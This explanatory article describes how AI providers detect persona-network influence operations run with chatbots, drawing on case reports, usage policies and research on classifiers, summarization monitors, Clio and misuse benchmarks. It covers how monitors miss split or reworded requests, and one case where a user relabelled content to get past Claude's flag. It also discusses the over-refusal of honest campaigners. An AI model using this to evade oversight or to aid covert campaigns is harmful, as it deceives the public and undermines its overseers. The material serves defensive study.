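The user ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset", although the user funded and coordinated the accounts. A research institute opposed to the Brotherhood might also load a long file of arguments into every session, but it would have no reason to describe paid accounts as independent.

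Anthropic's evidence about the network includes public activity on 4 June 2026, when accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. The doctrine file remains private, so outsiders cannot check the link to the UAE from the graphics alone.

Rules for staff can be just as revealing. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran a covert propaganda operation through a local radio station. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also asked for job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal process, then had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user gave it a neutral label and continued. A search for invented personas could have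 missed this case because the station and its employees were real.

### Few innocent matches

A rare request can be more useful to investigators than a common one. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to operators. If 40% of the operators and 1% of everyone else ask for batches of short comments, a search for such batches will find 40 operators and about 10,000 innocent customers, too many accounts for investigators to read closely.

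Now suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of the operators ask for help with a document about running fake accounts, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. A search for such requests finds only five operators, but it also finds only about ten innocent people, so an investigator can examine all of the roughly 15 accounts.

The five operators may also lead the provider to others. A status report can contain hashtags, website names and account numbers, which the provider can search for elsewhere or pass to a platform. In the Sneer Review case, users asked ChatGPT for a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

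The same calculation shows that the search misses 95 of the 100 operators. Someone who works alone may have no superior to inform and no staff to instruct. Large organisations may write their reports without a chatbot, or with one that the provider doesn't run. The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon had ChatGPT edit work reports, but other teams with the same duties may use a word processor.

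Lone operators may still need software. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts connected to the model with a program called "fake_news_3.py". Providers can't count on file names this revealing, but operators sometimes identify themselves in other ways. At least one user in a Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

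### Boasts and sales pitches

People who write reports for a superior or a client have a reason to exaggerate, as the misleading calculations in the Bogus Bylines reports suggest. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI warned that the claims in the Dark Clark reports did not necessarily match what the operators had achieved.

Sales documents may describe work that nobody has done yet. A user linked to Rybar, the Russian network, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services the network could offer, including running X and Telegram accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. The same user asked it to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI did not find activity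 on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals.

The Chinese users behind VAGue Focus, who invented organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence, also generated what looked like marketing material offering fake social media campaigns and tricks for recruiting intelligence sources. KIOS reports that this was consistent with what OpenAI had seen them do online, so the material was at least partly true.

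Numbers produced by software can be as unreliable as a salesman's. In the Malaysian case, a dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them because they came from the user's own tools. A vendor who sells artificial views would want the customer to see a large number, whether or not X had counted the same views.

Providers can also fail to distinguish a plan from its result. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered" at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. In its account of the UAE case, it describes ghost-written testimony for two speakers at the council's 62nd session but says it cannot confirm whether any of it reached the intended audience.

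Requests that contain false claims can still help identify a persona network. An operator who tells a client about 1,000 fake accounts but has only 200 is still running one. The exaggeration matters more when a provider estimates the network's size or effect, or blames a government for it. A name on a document may only show whom the operator hoped to impress.

### Journalists, researchers and safety teams

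Innocent users may handle the same documents as operators. Forbidden Stories, for example, obtained S2T's brochure about fake accounts in files leaked from the Colombian military. A reporter who asked a chatbot to summarise such a brochure would give it a detailed description of a persona network. A researcher might paste in a leaked police report for translation, and a teacher might use an old one in a lesson on propaganda.

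Staff who remove fake accounts from a platform use much of the same vocabulary as the operators who run them. A staff member might ask for help with a report that begins "we took down 200 accounts this week", and an operator's report might begin "we lost 200 accounts this week". A detector that counts words such as "fake accounts", "suspended" and "campaign" would give both reports similar scores.

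The user's requests can help distinguish an operator from a journalist working with an operation's documents. A journalist typically wants to know what a document means or whether its claims are true, whereas the Chinese official asked for edits that would make the reports read better. An operator may also ask for the next stage of the plan or return every month with new figures, but a reporter with a regular source could receive new documents every month too. If the provider's staff read those documents to determine which kind of user they have, they might learn enough to identify the reporter's source.

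Stated good intentions are little help in judging a request, because operators claim them too. The Malaysian platform posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, and its operator sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. Genuine safety teams might ask for many of the same dashboards to track suspicious accounts, but they would have little reason to ask for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account.

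## Political and marketing work that resembles a persona network

Suppose a motorists' association campaigns against a road toll under its own name, without inventing any personas, and uses a language model for much of the writing. It needs leaflets for different groups of voters, a few dozen short advertisements, a letter that supporters can send to the council, and a newspaper column for its chairwoman to sign. It also wants everything translated and adapted for Polish lorry drivers. An agency with 40 other clients does part of the work.

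The association deceives nobody, but its requests have many of the signatures of a persona network.

| Honest work | Signatures it shares with a persona network |
|---|---|
| Leaflets for commuters, shopkeepers and pensioners | One claim in several styles, lists of invented people |
| Advertising variants | Large batches, strict character limits, a fixed template |
| Letters for supporters to send | First-person texts by many speakers who all agree |
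| Speeches and columns for a named person | Text in someone else's voice, samples of that person's style, requests to sound less like a machine |
| An agency's work for its clients | Contradictory opinions, many social media accounts, weekly reports |
| Localisation | One message in several languages, output in a different language from the prompt |

In the leaflet requests, the invented people are readers. The association asks the model to write *to* a retired nurse who drives to hospital appointments, while an operator asks it to write *as* one. A provider can look for this difference in the prompts of a batch of any size. The difference is less useful for letters and columns, because honest customers also request those in the first person. An operator can also avoid the word "as" by asking for "a personal comment about the toll" and letting the model choose the speaker.

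How a customer uses a batch of model outputs does not reliably distinguish an advertiser from the operator of a persona network. Some advertising systems accept a dozen or more headlines and rotate them, so an advertiser, like an operator, may use every line the model returns.

Ghostwriting fits part of the definition of a sockpuppet, since the person named on the account did not write the posts. But when a press officer writes a minister's tweets, the minister is a real person who has agreed to the arrangement and is accountable for the posts. The provider sees only a user who pastes in samples of someone's writing and asks for more in the same voice, which is also what the users who impersonated an Iranian activist did. A remark such as "the minister wants a softer ending" suggests that the minister has read the draft, though anyone could type it.

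Agencies are harder still, because some do both kinds of work. In two of its nine cases from September 2026, Anthropic found that a working advertising or marketing firm ran the influence operation alongside ordinary commercial jobs. LKM Company, the French agency with about 70 invented news sites, required every article in a fixed JSON structure with formatted HTML, an exact character limit and three or four internal links. Anthropic concluded that the articles were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. A firm that writes blog posts for plumbers might send the same instructions, since its publishing software needs a predictable format and its clients want customers to find them. LKM Company differed from such a firm because its sites posed as independent local newsrooms.

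### The Kenyan tweets

In the case Anthropic labels GTG-54004, the Kenyan user who ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50 did both political and commercial work. The user supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often 50 drafts. Claude made the drafts sound more human and counted the characters. In several sessions it also put the tweets in a small interactive panel that let the user copy them all at once.

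Some tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, over electricity tariffs, with hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 general election, and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the organisation responsible, but thought the work was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. It put the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale because the tweets apparently failed to reach real people.

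The same user ran the identical process for Kenyan retail brands under the marketing name "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". One job turned a promotional announcement into tweets that looked like ordinary people's remarks, with a link in every fifth tweet. In a batch of 50, 40 tweets would have no link and would look less like advertising.

The political work was astroturfing, which means presenting an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. The user told Claude to make 50 tweets supporting the minister look like spontaneous grassroots comment and not like a coordinated campaign. The same tweets would not have been astroturfing if they had appeared on an account that openly belonged to the minister's party, because readers would have known who was speaking.

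By the same standard, the retail work was also dishonest, because it disguised a brand's announcement as unpaid talk. Anthropic does not quote the tweets, so we can't tell how dishonest they were. A tweet like "Half price this weekend" would only hide that the brand was behind it, while one like "I bought mine here and love it" would also invent a customer.

It is also unclear who posted the tweets. Anthropic describes a network of fake accounts, but adds that the case fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to manipulate public debate. If influencers posted some of the tweets, they were real people who had agreed to take part, and the deception was in hiding the client.

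Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI tipped it off about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that someone had returned after a ban. As far as the published report shows, the batches of 50 alone had not exposed the account to Anthropic. Anthropic has since built detections around the user's behaviour. If these rely on the template, they could flag the retail work as easily as the political work, along with any honest agency that requests tweets in the same way.

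### Three questions about the speaker

The prompts may not show whether such work deceives anyone, so the test has to be based on the published text: how many speakers appear in it for each real one, whether each named speaker agreed to the words, and whether readers can see who is paying. These criteria separate honest from dishonest versions of three borderline practices.

#### A letter drive

Suppose the council receives 3,000 letters against the toll, and the motorists' association organised all of them.

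| How the association got 3,000 letters | Speakers claimed | People who approved a letter | Claimed speakers per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members read, edited and sent their own | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| It added 2,000 invented residents to 1,000 members | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| It signed for its whole mailing list without asking | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

The one person in the last row is the employee who wrote the letter. All the names on the mailing list belong to real people, so a council that checked only whether the senders existed would find nothing wrong.

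Consent can also be partial. Members might tick a box that lets the association write on their behalf and never see the letter. They have agreed to oppose the toll, but perhaps not to call the mayor corrupt. Showing each member the letter before sending it would remove the doubt.

The association's sponsorship is clear if the letters mention its campaign. The association might instead have the model reword every letter so that councillors don't recognise a standard text. Each signature would still be genuine, but the councillors would believe that 3,000 people had each written their own letter.

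Even an honest letter-writing campaign looks to the provider like thousands of first-person complaints that make the same claim with different personal details. The source of those details may help distinguish it from a persona network. Real members supply their own names and reasons at irregular times, and some raise unrelated issues. The operator of a persona network has to invent the details or ask the model to do so, although a patient operator could imitate these irregularities.

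#### Paid influencers

If the association pays 30 influencers to post a text it has supplied, the speakers are 30 real people who have each agreed to post it. The posts are honest about their origin only if they mention the payment. The provider often can't tell whether they will, because an influencer may add "paid partnership" after the model has written the text. An instruction to leave out any mention of the payment would be strong evidence of concealment.

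Labeling a post as paid doesn't excuse an invented experience. If the supplied text has an influencer falsely claim that the toll closed her shop, readers will still be misled about her, even if they know she was paid.

#### A fictional mascot

A talking badger that advertises a breakfast cereal is one fictional speaker. No real person's consent is needed, and the company's name is on the account, so adults at least know who is behind it. The marketing team may still ask a language model for a backstory, a distinctive voice and 20 replies a day, much as an operator would for a sockpuppet. The account would become a sockpuppet if the team removed the company's name and replaced the badger with "Sarah, mother of two", an invented customer who says she loves the cereal.

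### The rules in force

Anthropic did not always make these distinctions. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. A signed leaflet from the motorists' association would have broken that rule, as would the operator's 20 fake residents.

In its *Usage policy update* (August 2025), Anthropic acknowledged users' complaints that the blanket ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version, which took effect that September, instead prohibited political work that was deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted particular voters.

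Anthropic revised the policy again in October 2026, effective 12 November. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the rules already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but the restrictions were scattered over several sections. The company merged them into one section that covers both political and commercial deception, so the Kenyan user's two lines of work now fall under the same heading.

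The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* addresses all three questions in some form. It prohibits creating fake personas to mislead people about where a message comes from or "how widely a view is held", and the examples include sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. It also prohibits impersonating real people, which covers signing a letter for someone who never agreed, and intentionally concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. The ban extends to building tools for such campaigns and selling them as a service.

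The policy bans misleading personas but exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, so it allows the badger's posts. But if a model chats with customers as the badger, the company must tell them at the start that they are talking to an AI.

It is less certain whether the letter drive is allowed. Another section prohibits automated messages to voters or public officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", but doesn't specify how many messages count as "at scale". Members who edit and send their own letters are arguably not sending automated messages, but an association that generates and sends 3,000 reworded letters itself probably is, even with every member's permission.

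Campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* gives voter information in different languages as an example of what is now allowed. Deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain prohibited.

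The new policy may also have loosened the rules for ghostwriters. The 2024 policy prohibited presenting Claude's output as human-generated, which, read literally, could have covered many ghostwritten speeches. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* found no such rule in the new text, although users still may not submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. Anthropic also dropped automatically published articles from its list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure. But it added a ban on seeding search engines and AI systems with sources falsely presented as independent. An agency can therefore publish articles for 70 plumbers on the plumbers' own sites, but it can't present 70 sites from one campaign as unrelated.

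The policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a business with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed by its users' behaviour, and suggests checking whether its terms of use cover this. A firm that sells letter-writing software to campaign groups would face the same problem if one group began inventing supporters.

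OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies were stricter about politics and prohibited political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. An association could lose its account under these rules for writing an honest campaign leaflet, so a ban for campaigning is weaker evidence of sockpuppets than a ban for deception.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including reviews written by a model. It also prohibits buying or selling fake followers and views to exaggerate the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose. A business that invents customers could be fined, but the rule does not cover political campaigns that invent supporters.

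### Overblocking and the effect of volume

Strict enforcement can harm small groups the most. A national party can pay a dozen people to write its leaflets, but a tenants' association with two volunteers may depend on a chatbot. If the chatbot refuses, or the provider suspends the account a week before the council votes, the tenants may not have time to find a replacement. Even a low rate of mistaken enforcement would affect many such groups, because honest users far outnumber people running persona networks.

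Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models rarely refuse simple, legitimate political requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests to write campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600.

The models scored lower in longer simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence operations, with 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar test with long, honest campaigns, so the results don't show how often a model would mistake the motorists' association for an influence operation. They also measure only the models' answers, and a customer can lose an account even if the model never refuses a request.

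Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, gives some support to the case for light enforcement. About 0.51% of American conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules, or roughly one violation for every 255 conversations about elections. But the analysis covers the consumer app, whereas the man in Bangladesh with 29 accounts connected his own software to Claude. Counting single conversations can also miss a persona network whose requests look harmless one at a time.

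The argument for limiting volume applies even when every sender is real and every sponsor is named. A letter to the council used to take perhaps half an hour, so 3,000 letters showed that many people cared enough to spend the time. If a model writes each one in seconds, 3,000 letters show only that 3,000 people clicked a link. Councillors could then overestimate how strongly people feel, and a resident who wrote alone might get less attention. Groups with large mailing lists would gain the most.

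Petitions and form letters existed long before chatbots, and officials have learned to discount them. Sending many messages also doesn't guarantee influence. The Philippine operators who tried to flood a broadcaster's comment section supplied only a small share of the comments there. A council's inbox is more vulnerable than a comment section because somebody may have to open every letter.

A provider would find it hard to set a fair limit on the number of letters, since 3,000 letters could come from 3,000 residents or from one employee. Anthropic's policy prohibits spam but sets no numerical threshold for it. The council receiving the letters can handle the volume better, because it can count form letters together and ask senders to confirm that they live in the town. Neither measure works well if a model has reworded every letter to hide the common text, so a provider has more reason to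 refuse the rewording than to refuse the letters.

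## How classifiers combine the signals

The motorists' association and the operator with 20 invented residents might both order complaints about the toll in batches, reuse one template and paste in a list of social media accounts. None of these signs can distinguish the two customers on its own, so a provider has to combine several. Software must do most of this because a large provider handles far more conversations than its staff could read.

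### Five stages of review

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) outlines how the company checks the use of its models. Microsoft has published a similar outline for Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who reports using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The conversation so far | An answer or a refusal | Anthropic, OpenAI |
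| Fast classifier | A prompt or an answer | A type of harm, sometimes with a severity | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Summary | One interaction, then hundreds of summaries for one user | A short report with a harm level | Anthropic |
| Account score | Flags over time, with their severity | A score or a ranked list of users | Microsoft |
| Human review | The report or the flagged requests | A warning, a ban or no action | Anthropic, Microsoft |

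The order can vary. Classifiers can run while the model is answering, and a tip from another company can send an account straight to an investigator, as happened in Kenya.

Refusals work best when a request is openly harmful. In Anthropic's election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes with single requests but failed in 6% of the longer conversations that imitated influence operations. If real attempts went the same way, an operator would succeed in about one of every 20 such conversations. The true failure rate on single harmful requests could still be as high as about 1%, because the test included only 300 of them.

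Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a human prompting each step. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, and Anthropic thought both would still need substantial human direction. None of these tests measured whether Anthropic would have noticed the operator's account.

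Anthropic's fast classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or specially trained to recognise one kind of harm. Several can run at once. If one detects a possible request for spam, the system can add instructions that change Claude's answer, and in a few cases it can stop the answer. Microsoft also checks prompts and answers in real time and filters them according to set thresholds.

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers for weapons than about those for influence operations. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes training the weapons classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what the model may discuss. Such rules suit chemistry better than politics. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a complaint about a toll is harmful only if the speaker is fake, so a classifier given just one of the operator's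 requests would probably score it low.

Summaries make patterns across many interactions visible. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps Anthropic monitor how customers use Claude to operate computers. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that assigns a harm level and cites typical interactions.

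The researchers give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which makes money from fake ad clicks, and only the repetition shows which is more likely. In the toll campaign, one summary might include 20 complaints by different residents, while the report on the account might also show that the user orders 20 more every weekday and pastes in the same list of account names.

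Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. Those figures do not cover the reports on whole accounts, which Sumers and colleagues say are harder to measure. Anthropic later said the method can help spot automated influence operations.

Microsoft's account score depends on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe the content is, and whether the user seems to intend it, for example by repeatedly trying to trick the model into breaking its rules. Microsoft (2024) describes a related feature that lists either all users above a threshold or a fixed number with the highest scores. Administrators at the business that bought the service decide whether to act. An operator whose individual requests all look harmless could score close to zero.

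Human reviewers at Anthropic start with the report on the account. If it suggests a violation, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. At Microsoft, a language model usually checks the flagged material first, and employees review it if the model's result is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain. An honest agency could respond by naming its clients, though a sockpuppet operator could invent some. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

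### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a provider wants to know how likely it is that an account belongs to a persona network, given the signals it has triggered. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the share of persona-network accounts that trigger it, divided by the share of all other accounts that do. If *N* means that the account belongs to a network and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the signals, then

log [P(*N* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) / P(not *N* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)] = log [P(*N*) / P(not *N*)] + Σᵢ log [P(*s*ᵢ | *N*) / P(*s*ᵢ | not *N*)]

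The left side is the posterior log-odds, the logarithm of the odds after seeing the signals. It equals the prior log-odds, which depend only on how common persona networks are, plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios. A classifier need not calculate this explicitly, but the provider can use the formula to see how much evidence it needs.

The invented provider from earlier has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to persona networks. Its batch detector flags accounts that order many short comments at once. It catches 90% of the network accounts, or 90, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. Only about 0.9% of the flagged accounts therefore belong to persona networks.

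The provider then adds a list detector, which flags accounts that paste in lists of social media account names. It catches 80% of the network accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and its errors are independent of the batch detector's. Among the accounts that the batch detector flagged, the list detector also flags 72 of the 90 network accounts and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. As a result, 42% of the accounts flagged by both detectors belong to networks.

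The formula gives the same result. The batch detector has a likelihood ratio of 90 and the list detector has one of 80, so they add 1.95 and 1.90 in base-10 logarithms.

| Evidence | Log-odds | Odds of a persona network | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.00 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Batch detector | −2.05 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| Batch and list detectors | −0.14 | 1 to 1.4 | 42% |

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If an account triggers the batch detector but not the list detector, the odds that it belongs to a network fall to about a fifth of what they were, because 20% of network accounts lack such a list but 99% of other accounts do. If the provider requires both signals, it misses 28 of the 100 network accounts, compared with ten using the batch detector alone.

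### Signals that overlap

Adding the log likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among network accounts and among innocent accounts. Marketing agencies make the signals correlated among innocent accounts, because they request batches of short texts for advertising and also paste in lists of account names when managing their clients' accounts.

Suppose that each detector still flags 1% of innocent accounts overall, but that some of those accounts belong to agencies that always trigger both.

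| Agencies that trigger both detectors | Innocent accounts flagged by both | Share of flagged accounts in persona networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 42% |
| 100 | 198 | 27% |
| 500 | 590 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 2,064 | 3.4% |

With 2,000 such agencies, or 0.2% of all accounts, the list detector loses almost all its benefit. About 21% of the innocent accounts that trigger the batch detector also trigger the list detector, so the second signal's likelihood ratio is 3.9 instead of 80. A provider that kept adding the original numbers would believe that 42% of the flagged accounts belonged to persona networks, and could ban more than 2,000 honest customers as a result.

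The same error can arise within one account. Suppose a hotel's template for answering reviews resembles a reply farm's, and each request gets a likelihood ratio of only 2. If the provider treats 20 such requests as independent, they multiply the odds by about a million, and the estimated probability that the hotel is a persona network rises to 99%. But all 20 requests contain the same template, so the later ones add almost no evidence.

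A classifier's flags can also overlap with the model's refusals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests, each rewritten in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The model being tested treated the softly worded versions as less harmful and tended to answer them. Averaging the scores of two monitors helped little, with only one of 21 pairs beating the best single monitor.

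Training helped much more. After researchers trained Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, on all three wordings of each request, it caught 98% of the requests that the model had answered, up from 24%. The same training without the rewritten versions raised the share only to 42%. But a careful reader could find the harmful aim in the text of those requests, which may not be true of the toll operator's order for 20 complaints.

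A provider can correct for overlap by measuring the list detector only on accounts that the batch detector has already flagged, or by training one classifier on all the signals together. Both methods require many accounts whose true type is known. The provider can also look for a signal that agencies rarely trigger. Under the invented rates used earlier, a request for help with a document about running fake accounts would have a likelihood ratio of 5,000, but only 5% of operators would make one.

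### Clio and coordinated abuse

All these detectors require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had specified. A model first extracts several attributes of each conversation, such as its language and the user's task (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Software converts the task description into an embedding and groups similar conversations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A model then writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts can browse the groups from broad categories, such as writing help, down to narrow ones.

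The system is meant to reveal these patterns without exposing individual users. The models leave private information out of their descriptions, software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes summaries that still contain private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

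A minimum group size like that could hide a small persona network, so Anthropic turns off both the minimum and the final privacy check for safety investigations. It also lets a few authorised employees trace a group back to its accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of abuse that Clio helped to uncover:

- Many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the company concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.
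- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role play.
- Several accounts resold access to Claude without permission.

None of these was an influence operation, although the keyword accounts nearly fit the pattern of a persona network. Tamkin and colleagues say a simple search for matching text would have missed several of the attempts, but they do not say how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent. Anthropic later said that Clio, summaries and classifiers had together helped it detect and investigate the cases in its March 2025 report, including the firm that ran more than 100 political personas.

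Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about US politics and then used Clio to group them. Staff reviewed the groups and sometimes read individual conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules still banned at the time. The search worked as intended, but much of what it found may have been honest work.

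In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. This test measured how well Clio sorted conversations by subject, not how well it detected abuse. Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers, which had wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed translations of explicit text. The researchers relied on a score from Claude to decide which conversations were harmful. Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, because a group can contain innocent users.

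### Monitors that read a sequence of requests

Clio summarises conversations in bulk. Other researchers have built monitors that follow a single conversation as it develops, mostly to catch people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. In 2025, Chen and colleagues published DecomposedHarm, a collection of such tasks, and found that mixing unrelated innocent requests into a task made it harder to recognise. The Kenyan user's advertising jobs might have obscured the political ones in the same way, even if unintentionally.

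*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences from that collection. The harmful sequences had a median of seven requests. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote an AI agent's response to each request and simulated the tools the agent used. The same model then acted as the monitor, in several versions that differed in how much of the conversation they received and what they had to judge.

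The next table compares four monitors. Each was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counted as on time if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent completed the harmful goal.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful conversations caught | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
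| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Giving the monitor the whole conversation raised the share it caught from 78% to about 95%. But most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that was harmless in itself. In persona work, an early flag might fall on someone who has requested 20 biographies but no comments yet, and who could still be a novelist.

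The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because no harm followed. A provider that scores accounts might disagree, since a refused request for fake personas is still evidence about the user.

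The 10% limit on false positives is far too high for a search through all of a provider's customers. In the hypothetical group of one million accounts, a classifier at that limit would raise almost 100,000 false alarms and about 96 correct ones. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is rarer in reality than in a benchmark, and they avoid measures that depend on how common it is.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor under more realistic conditions in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, hiding simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and chatbots. Their monitor also collects weak signs of misuse from different accounts, because an attacker may give each account only one step of the attack. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it.

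With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while wrongly blocking something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second caught 55%, both at an error rate of 1.47%.

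Looking beyond a single conversation helped in both tests, but it also produced many false alarms. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would disrupt about 400 harmless ones. Persona networks might also be harder to detect than these hacking attacks, whose steps eventually add up to a break-in. Someone ordering comments for a persona network may never request anything that an honest campaign wouldn't.

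### A simulated Telegram

To test a detector of coordinated accounts, researchers need to know which accounts are coordinated, and on a real platform they almost never do. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore created their own campaigns. They added fake channels to 1.07 million messages they had collected from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts in 2025. They also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote for 100 channels based on real ones.

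Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. In the real data, every fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that promoted a fictional claim. The researchers varied the wording, timing, links and language to create 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times. Five detectors then ranked all the channels by how suspicious they looked.

The table gives the AUC of each detector for four campaigns of ten channels in the real data. Guessing scores 0.5.

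| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, spread over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Different personas, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

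An operator can easily defeat the first three detectors by leaving out links, staggering the timing and having a language model reword each post. Comparing posts by meaning, using multilingual embeddings, still found every campaign that pushed its claim four times a day. It did much worse on the quiet persona campaign, where the AUC was 0.87 but only about 3% of the ten most suspicious channels were fake. This was even though ten of the roughly 200 channels were fake, a base rate about 500 times higher than in the example of one million accounts.

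The detector also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. To catch 80% of the fake channels in that quiet campaign, it had to flag 17% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of real channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, and only eight channels were Israeli. Channels that relay the same sources resemble one another even without secret coordination, so a provider that looked for similar outputs might also flag one party's supporters more often than another's.

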